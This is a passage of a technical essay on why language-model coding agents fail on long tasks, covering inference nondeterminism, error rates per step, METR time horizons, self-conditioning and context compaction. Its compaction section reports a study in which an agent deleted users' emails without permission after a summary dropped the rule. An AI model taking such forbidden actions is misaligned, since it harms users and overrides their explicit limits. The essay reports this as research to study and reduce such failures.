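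The order of additions for the same request depends on how many other requests the server is handling, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains. A server processes many requests together in a batch, on a chip with many cores. With a large batch, each core can take one piece of work and add up its numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end.

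The tiny differences usually don't change the output. But when two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a difference in a late digit can swap their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the model generates the rest from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a chip gave exactly the same answer all 1,000 times it ran one large matrix multiplication, but the answer changed when the batch size changed. This showed that variation in the results does not usually come from chance differences in when the cores finish, as many engineers had thought.

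The lab then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

The lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The lab had made little effort to optimise the fix, so the slowdown may be smaller now.

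Calculating with more digits also makes greedy decoding more repeatable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits, with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers differed between at least two of the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

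Scores varied less on code. On a mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups, which is only about three of the competition's 30 problems. On easy programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.67 points in BF16 and 0.37 in FP32. Reasoning models varied more than the others, probably because they write much longer texts and often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token.

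FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as repeatable.

### Few leading models still offer the choice

The strongest hosted models mostly fix the temperature, as noted earlier, but companies handle a request for a low one in different ways:

| Model | What happens to a request for temperature 0 |
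|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | The developer has to remove the setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The setting is available only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The request fails with an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The model accepts it |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The model ignores it |

The rules for the GPT-6 models come from OpenAI. The error from Claude Fable 5.1 is in the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) still mention requests that change the temperature of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Schmalbach (2026), a software developer, reports the behaviour of the two Gemini models from Google's migration guide.

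Ignoring the setting is the most likely of these to mislead, because a program that sets the temperature to 0 keeps running after a switch to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its owner may still believe that the model decodes greedily.

The loss is probably small for anyone who only wants correct code, since the experiments found little or no benefit from going below the recommended temperature. The loss matters more to someone who wants to repeat a result exactly.

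### What a repeatable answer is worth

Suppose that a model, asked many times for the same program, writes a faulty one 30% of the time. If the calculation is made repeatable, the model returns the same program on every request. If that program is in effect picked at random from those the model could have written, there is a 30% chance that the user always gets a faulty program and a 70% chance that they never do.

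In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that fixing a single answer to each prompt is often a bad trade, because it hides how often the model would fail. A model that looks perfectly reliable on one wording of a request may also fail on a paraphrase. They would rather have a stable failure rate and a stable meaning than identical text.

They are right that one repeatable success is poor evidence of reliability. But much of their case is against greedy decoding, and a model's output can be repeatable without it. A computer's random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, a model at temperature 1 draws the same tokens again. A developer can therefore sample with a hundred different seeds to measure the failure rate and still replay any failure.

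The real benefit is exact replay, which Joshi and colleagues themselves accept is extremely valuable for debugging and for testing whether a change has broken something. Suppose an agent calls `drag` with the inputs in the wrong order. An engineer who can replay the run can add the function's definition to the prompt, change nothing else, and see whether the call comes out right. Without exact replay, a correct call on the next attempt might be due to the definition or to luck.

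Replaying an agent's run exactly requires identical command output as well as a repeatable model. A test program may report that it finished in 8.31 seconds on one run and 8.29 on the next. Those digits enter the context and can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The harness therefore has to record what every command returned and feed back the same text. Even an exact replay will repeat the faulty call to `drag` until somebody changes the prompt, the model or the code.

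## Does the error rate stay constant as the task grows?

LeCun's formula uses a single error rate for a whole program. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps and the first step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. If the rate stays at 0.1%, the program has a 37% chance of being correct. If the rate climbs evenly to 0.5% by the last step, that chance is about 5%, and if it drops evenly to 0.02%, the chance is about 55%. A short test can't distinguish these cases because all three start with the same error rate.

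The evidence comes from artificial tasks, in which researchers can check every step, and from agents' results on software tasks of different lengths. The two kinds of evidence seem at first to conflict.

### A task that is hard only because it is long

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that only its length should cause errors. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn the researchers supply a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are `apple` (12) and `table` (−30), the correct totals are 12 and −18. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it has nothing to plan because each word it receives determines the next step.

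The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, the chance would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Falling below 50% within 15 turns requires an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn.

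The error rate rose during the run. Sinha and colleagues measured it by checking whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that reports 13 for `apple` and then −17 for `table` has therefore made one mistake, not two. The rise shows that later turns were less accurate, and wasn't just an old mistake carried forward in the sum.

### Planting errors in the history

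As the run goes on, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the invented answers were right, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 had to come from the length of the context. Any further drop when some were wrong had to come from the errors.

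Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

Their suggested explanation is that developers train these models mainly to predict what comes next in a text. A page that already contains several wrong sums is more likely to contain another than a page of correct ones, so a model that predicts text well will tend to add more wrong sums to such a page. The same tendency to continue a pattern helps a model follow the examples in a prompt or a project's naming style. But if an agent has already written twelve calls to `drag` with the inputs in the wrong order, it could repeat the mistake in the thirteenth, because the earlier calls act as examples.

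Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the rate of errors planted in the history rose.

Reasoning before answering removed the self-conditioning effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible causes. Reasoning models get extra training that rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue the pattern of the earlier text. The experiment also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn from scratch. For models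 without reasoning, deleting old turns from the context reduced self-conditioning, while asking them to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate it.

The researchers also found self-conditioning in agents that did household tasks in a text-based world, shopped on a simulated website or answered general research questions. None of these tasks involved code. A coding agent gets error messages from outside the model, which might interrupt a run of mistakes. But a mistake that causes no error message would stay in the context as an example for the model to follow.

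A second experiment measured how many additions a model could do in one response while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column below gives the error rate per step that would produce each result if the rate were constant:

| Model (all from 2025) | Steps in one response | Implied errors per step |
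|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These counts are now out of date. Even models that answer without written reasoning have improved quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without such reasoning, completes half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028.

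### Measuring tasks in human time

Real software tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so the evaluation group METR measures their length by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled programmers attempt each task against the clock, and the average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success p for a task of length t:

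p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

The times are how long the tasks take humans, and agents usually finish much faster. METR also excludes long tasks that are just a series of short ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, while tracking down a series of connected bugs can count as a long task. Because the parts of a large program depend on each other, this measure is more relevant to it than a count of additions is.

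### A half-life for agents

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human time that a task takes, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. An agent would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks:

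p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of tokens, so every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 32% to be more exact. METR's estimates for three models, rounded in GPT-4's case, give much lower ratios:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant rate | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 77 seconds | 0.15 |
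| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 0.07 |

The LessWrong user tdo (2025) recorded both GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform* when they came out. The Opus 4.6 figures date from February 2026, and in March METR corrected a mistake that affected its measurements. Only a very large correction would raise the ratio to 0.32.

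Compared with a constant rate, then, the agents failed too many short tasks and completed too many long ones. A failure rate that falls as the agent works would produce this pattern. One could imagine that an agent is most likely to go wrong while it is working out what to do, and that it becomes safer once it has a sound approach. Analysts have tested this with the Weibull curve,

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

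where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since abandoned the half-life and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

For the same half-life, a failure rate that falls during a task would make long programs more likely to succeed, but it would also shorten the tasks a model can complete with near-certainty. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would complete 99% of tasks that take a person two minutes. On METR's curve with GPT-5's ratio of 0.18, β is about 0.81 and the 99% horizon is about half a minute. Both figures are extrapolations, as METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many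 more tasks, all very short, and one or two broken tasks could change the result.

### What an hour of human time means

The low ratios may partly come from the way METR measures difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises roughly as METR assumes outside that range.

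A task that takes a person 20 minutes therefore isn't much harder for an AI system than one that takes 5. This contradicts a constant failure rate per minute, at least over that range, because a constant rate would give the longer task four times the risk. Horizons that fall in the flat stretch, such as GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, can also move a long way when the success rate changes by a few percentage points. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

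For 29% of the tasks, METR had to use an expert's estimate of the human time instead of a measurement, often because too few people had succeeded. Despite these problems, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a more recent doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth in a year. By May 2026 the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

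*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success was hard to define or slow to confirm. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the difference to training, because developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests but not for a good choice of research direction.

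In a long programming project, a test can show whether a function returns the right number, but a bad way of dividing the program into modules may cause trouble only months later. An agent's horizon on tasks with automatic tests probably overstates how long it can work well on decisions whose faults appear that late.

### Horizons inside OpenAI

Data from AI companies' own work suggest that the overstatement is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how coding agents perform on work for the company's researchers. The agents complete 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An earlier OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) and published in September, announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks,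 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, since a system can complete some tasks that long and still fail about half of the much shorter ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the new data to criticize the benchmarks. He cites a benchmark-based estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central internal estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

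The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, so it isn't METR's own measurement. It is also above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its own tasks. METR's human times come from programmers who were new to each task, and METR thinks these times are probably too long for somebody who already knows the project. A job that takes a newcomer four hours might take an OpenAI researcher one, so the same success would count towards a shorter horizon at OpenAI.

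Impossible tasks are another complication, which Naam discusses in reply to critics. If more than a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. But it seems unlikely that these differences explain a 33-fold gap. METR itself found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

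OpenAI's figures also fit the half-life model badly. An agent with a constant failure rate that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take between 34 and 69 minutes, but the internal estimate was about 12 minutes. Agents fail short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, both in everyday research and in METR's tests.

### Why a falling curve doesn't prove a falling rate

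Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success is then 80% for tasks of about 20 minutes and 50% for tasks of about 97 minutes, and the ratio of those lengths is 0.21. The rate appears to fall because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks that last two hours, so most of its successes at that length are on easy ones.

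Agents' tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs diverge early but usually end the same way. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Ord had mentioned in a footnote to the 2025 proposal that a mixture of rates would look like a falling rate.

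Zhao proves that if a curve of METR's form has a ratio below 1/4, as the curves for all three models in the table do, then a constant, falling or rising failure rate within each task could have produced it, provided that tasks differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Repeated runs of the same task do help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is constant within each task, four runs of a 15-minute task are as likely to all succeed as one run of an equally difficult one-hour task. The ordinary 50% horizon should then be four times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that in METR's data it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times that length, averaged over models.

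In Zhao's model this corresponds to a k of about 1.6 within each task, well above 1. Doubling a task's length roughly triples the accumulated risk, so the failure rate rises. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, splitting it into two half-hour tasks would raise the chance of finishing both to 63%, as long as each half starts afresh and carries the lower risk of a short task. Splitting would not help if the rate were constant. Zhao cites an anonymous 2026 paper in which a different calculation, using METR's data, also gave a rising rate.

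### The same steps inside a longer task

Both calculations assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has just one length. Zhao tested the assumption on an artificial task that comes in two lengths. The model starts from a given number and repeatedly applies

x_k = a_k × x_(k−1) + b_k

taking the values of a_k and b_k from two lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are identical to the whole of the 24-step version.

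Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the same first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when another 24 steps followed. Three further comparisons with new problems showed falls of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. The fall was larger for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, which was 31.5 points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

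The longer lists caused most of Qwen3-8B's fall. Zhao separated the causes of the 9.5-point fall and found that longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3, while a small difference in wording raised it by 3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of any modern context window. A plausible explanation is that the model has more trouble keeping its place among twice as many similar numbers. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for only about half of the fall.

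The failure rate also rose within the long runs. If the second 24 steps had failed no more often than the first 24, at least half of the runs in the first experiment would have got all 48 steps right. The actual share was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant rate would give. Zhao followed each run only to its first wrong step, so earlier wrong answers can't have caused the rise. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a constant error rate, even though it removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

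The evidence for a rising error rate is strongest in small models doing artificial arithmetic. In METR's software tasks, a rising rate fits the repeated runs best, but the rate could still be constant within each task if long tasks are harder from the start. It could also fall, because agents can test their work and use finished code as a guide for what they write next. If the rate rises or long tasks are harder from the start, a user who estimates the chance of finishing a long task from results on short ones will be too optimistic.

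Zhao notes that Mahendrakar (2026) recommends testing agents on shorter and longer versions of realistic tasks. For code, researchers could ask an agent for a program with ten features, then for one with forty features that begins with the same ten, and compare how often those ten work in each program.

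## Does a larger or better-managed context remove the errors?

Long tasks may be harder than short ones partly because the context window fills up. Researchers can test this by enlarging the window, or changing how the harness uses it, while keeping the model and tasks the same. If errors then disappear, the context probably caused them.

### More room for the same model

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. In the control configuration, the model receives the whole conversation in order, and the run stops when the conversation no longer fits in the window, even if the agent is halfway through an edit. The treatment adds three things:

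- Fixed rules shorten older tool results, such as test logs and the contents of files, once the prompt fills half the window. The newest four results stay complete. Older ones keep their beginning and end, and the permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles.
- A detector looks for stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way, and inserts a message telling the model to try something else.
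- Safeguards deal with a few predictable command problems, such as setup commands that print far too much text.

The shortening doesn't need a model. In one run it cut a result of 26,684 characters to 512.

The main experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with greedy decoding. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro and FeatureBench, which also consist of work on whole repositories. The agents completed this many:

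| Benchmark | Context window (tokens) | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (169 tasks) | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro (316 tasks) | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench (183 tasks) | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the control completed 59 more tasks with the largest window than with the smallest. The treatment recovered 29 of those, about half, without a larger window. At 262,144 tokens, fewer than 1% of runs filled the window, and the treatment made almost no difference to how many tasks were completed. The model still failed about 40% of the Verified tasks, two thirds of the Pro tasks and nearly all of FeatureBench. A larger window would have prevented few, if any, of these failures, since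 almost none of the runs filled the one they had.

The treatment did help with partial solutions on FeatureBench. In the small window, patches newly passed an average of 19.6% of the required tests, up from 10.5%. In the large window, the average rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, possibly because the treatment interrupted stalled work. But Lewis tested the rules only together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

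The comparison also favours the treatment in one way, because the control stops when the window is full, whereas most current harnesses compact the session and continue. On SWE-bench Verified with the smallest window, the treated agents took about twice as many turns in total as the control (6,517 against 3,280). Three other open-weight models also completed more tasks with the treatment in this setting. Devstral gained the most, going from 22 completed tasks to 53.

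### Ways to continue past the window

Few people run an agent in 20,480 tokens, but a long enough project fills any window. A harness can then continue in several ways, and each one swaps some errors for others:

| Method | Error it prevents | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest text | The run stops with the work half done | The agent repeats old work or breaks an early rule |
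| Shorten old text by fixed rules | Long logs and files crowd out new evidence | The cut removes a detail that the agent needs later |
| Have a model summarise the session | The agent loses the goal and its place in the work | The summary omits a rule or states something false |
| Keep notes in files | Compaction erases a decision | The notes go out of date, or the agent never rereads them |
| Search again when needed | The agent relies on an old copy of a file | The agent doesn't know that anything is missing, so it doesn't search |
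| Start a new session from a written handoff | Old mistakes and clutter influence new code | The new session lacks whatever the handoff left out |

Most harnesses combine several of these methods. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Claude Code first compresses large tool outputs and generates a summary only if that isn't enough. OpenAI's Codex uses only summaries and warns users that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

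Searching again retrieves the current code only if the search tool is up to date. Many search tools work from an index or a cache, and *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) points out that these have to match the current files. If the index lags behind the agent's edits, a search for `drag` may return the old order of inputs.

A handoff can also miss things outside the project's files. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a repair task in which the agent's progress depended on a database elsewhere on the machine. A record of the code changes did not include the database. Restoring a complete copy of the machine cut the next agent's token use nearly in half.

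*KVMem* (2026) explains that summaries have a more basic weakness, which is that the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Two different sessions can also produce the same summary. If one project measures angles in radians and another in degrees, and both summaries read "rotation functions finished", an agent that has only the summary can't determine which project it is working on.

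### One rule through two summaries

Suppose a developer starts a session by writing "all angles are in radians" and asks for a navigation program. The agent writes a file of rotation functions, and the context fills up. The first summary includes the line "`rotation.py` written, angles in radians", which records the rule as a detail of one file rather than a requirement for the whole program.

The agent tests the file and moves on to other parts until the context fills again. The model writes the second summary from the first one and the newer work, and records "`rotation.py` finished, tests pass". Nothing in the context mentions radians any more. In a new file, the agent calls `rotate(wind, 90)` to turn the wind direction a quarter circle. Python raises no error, but the function treats 90 as radians, which is 14 full turns plus about 117 degrees, so the wind direction is wrong by about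 27 degrees.

The second summary could not have restored the rule, because the first had already narrowed it. An exception to the rule would be even more likely to be lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries discard exact values, edge cases and exceptions first. If the developer had added that one data file uses degrees, the first summary might well have left that out.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured losses of this kind. Their agents had to rebuild command-line programs under three rules: no copying of the original, no use of the internet, and no solution derived from the original or wrapped around it. The harness instructed the summarising model to keep any constraints that should persist, but the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65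 in the thirtieth. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

The first summary dropped 31% of the rules. If each later summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules, about 2.9 of the three would have been missing on average by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, probably because some models restate the rules every time while others drop them right away.

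The agents' scores barely reflected the loss. Compacting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although it meant many more compactions. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors should grow faster than the number of summaries, because each summary adds its own losses and mistakes to those of the last. The two newer models didn't show this pattern on these benchmarks. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the goal never changing and the work being saved in files, which lets the agent recover nearly everything except the rules. A good score therefore doesn't show that the agent still has its instructions.

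Real sessions contain more instructions that appear only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between people and coding agents, in which users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The loss rate for a rule about units probably falls between these figures, since the agent can sometimes work out the rule from the existing code.

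An earlier study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found much heavier losses. It took 126 constraints from GitHub issues and tested several ways of compacting agents' long attempts to resolve those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Most of the summarising models were small, which may explain part of the difference from Salle and colleagues' figure. That figure also includes feature requests, which summaries usually keep.

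Wang and colleagues also asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule.

Their remedy is to keep such rules out of the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting rule into a list, which the harness attaches unchanged to every new summary. This preserved over 90% of the rules in simulated chats, tool use and research. A developer can protect a rule like "all angles are in radians" in much the same way by putting it in the project's guidance file, which the harness includes in every request.

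Keeping a rule in the context doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. When Wang and colleagues restated the email rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models can also become less likely to follow prohibitions during a long conversation, even without compaction.

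### Summaries that state something false

Compaction can also reverse a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a user wanted to copy text from the coding program Pi without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and had decided to build one. But the decision appeared only in its reasoning, and the agent hadn't written any of the extension's code when the context filled up.

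Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from this moment many times and counted how often the agent carried out its plan:

| Treatment of the earlier history | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| User's messages and agent's visible text kept word for word | 24 of 35 |
| Short digest made by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's usual summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |

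Of the 35 model-written summaries, 26 falsely and flatly stated that an extension could not do the job. Pi's summariser isn't given the agent's reasoning, so the decision was missing from its input. Some agents then repeated the false claim as their own finding. The claim doesn't fully explain the lost plans, however, because agents with strongly negative summaries did not clearly do worse than the others.

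The word-for-word method also lets an agent look up its old reasoning. When Woolford and Suzuki blocked that, 40 of 70 runs still kept the plan. The agent could often recover the plan from its visible remarks, such as a note that it would check how extensions connect to the interface. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer hosted model, 14 of 20 runs kept the plan under this version, compared with none of 20 under Pi's summaries.

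The researchers chose this single session because compaction had gone wrong in it, and they designed the word-for-word method themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often summaries ruin a plan. But an agent can easily avoid the problem by writing its decisions to a file as it makes them and rereading the file after compaction.

Summaries seem to preserve the agent's own results better. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), data-analysis agents rewrote their working memory at every step, and on one benchmark most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed. However, the rewriting raised costs by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 and led some agents to check the same values repeatedly. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 made 100 or more calls in 42% of its runs with rewriting and in none without it.

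### Cutting text without rewriting it

CliffCompaction avoids summaries altogether. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, let the context grow to a fixed limit and then apply these rules:

- Keep the standing instructions, the first request and the latest turns in full.
- Keep tool results of up to 500 characters and drop longer ones.
- Reduce each older command to its name and main arguments, so that the agent can run it again.
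- Cut each older passage of the agent's thinking to 300 characters.
- Discard everything that remains from the previous compaction.

Because of the last rule, the method never compacts the output of an earlier compaction. The surviving text keeps its original wording, but almost nothing from before the previous compaction remains. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues accept this loss because they consider a mostly correct summary more dangerous. Such a summary looks complete, so the model has little reason to reopen the files, whereas a visible gap next to the command that would fill it makes the loss obvious.

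An instruction such as "all angles are in radians" stays in the context through every compaction if it is in the first request. If the user adds it an hour later, it disappears after at most two compactions unless the agent has saved it in a file or keeps mentioning it.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of jobs done through a computer's command line, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 59.2% with its full window, at a cost of $0.40 per task. With smaller limits, the two methods compared as follows:

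| Context limit (tokens) | Model-written summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

The advantage over the full window is within the normal variation between runs, but the advantage over summaries at 16,000 tokens is larger than that variation. Halving the cost without lowering the score is also useful.

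The differences were smaller on SWE-bench Verified. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the later Kimi K2.7 solved 71.3% of the tasks with CliffCompaction, 70.3% with summaries and 72.8% when the harness dropped the oldest turns. But dropping old turns cost 9% more than not compacting, because providers charge much less for text that is identical to the beginning of the previous request, and removing the oldest turn changes that beginning every time.

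The longest runs were on KernelBench, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites code for graphics chips to make it faster. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before reaching 200 steps, and the final code was on average 1.30 times as fast as the original. With CliffCompaction, the code was 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. Lack of room was clearly the obstacle. The choice of compaction method mattered less, since summaries reached 3.47 times at about the same cost. KernelBench suits any kind of compaction, because the latest code is in a file and a timing test shows whether a change has helped.

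### Complete harnesses in ordinary use

Lewis and the CliffCompaction team changed one part of a harness, often with very little context space. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) instead compared three complete harnesses at their normal settings. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure chance variation. Claude Code and OpenCode compact long sessions automatically. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't manage the context, so a run ends if the window overflows.

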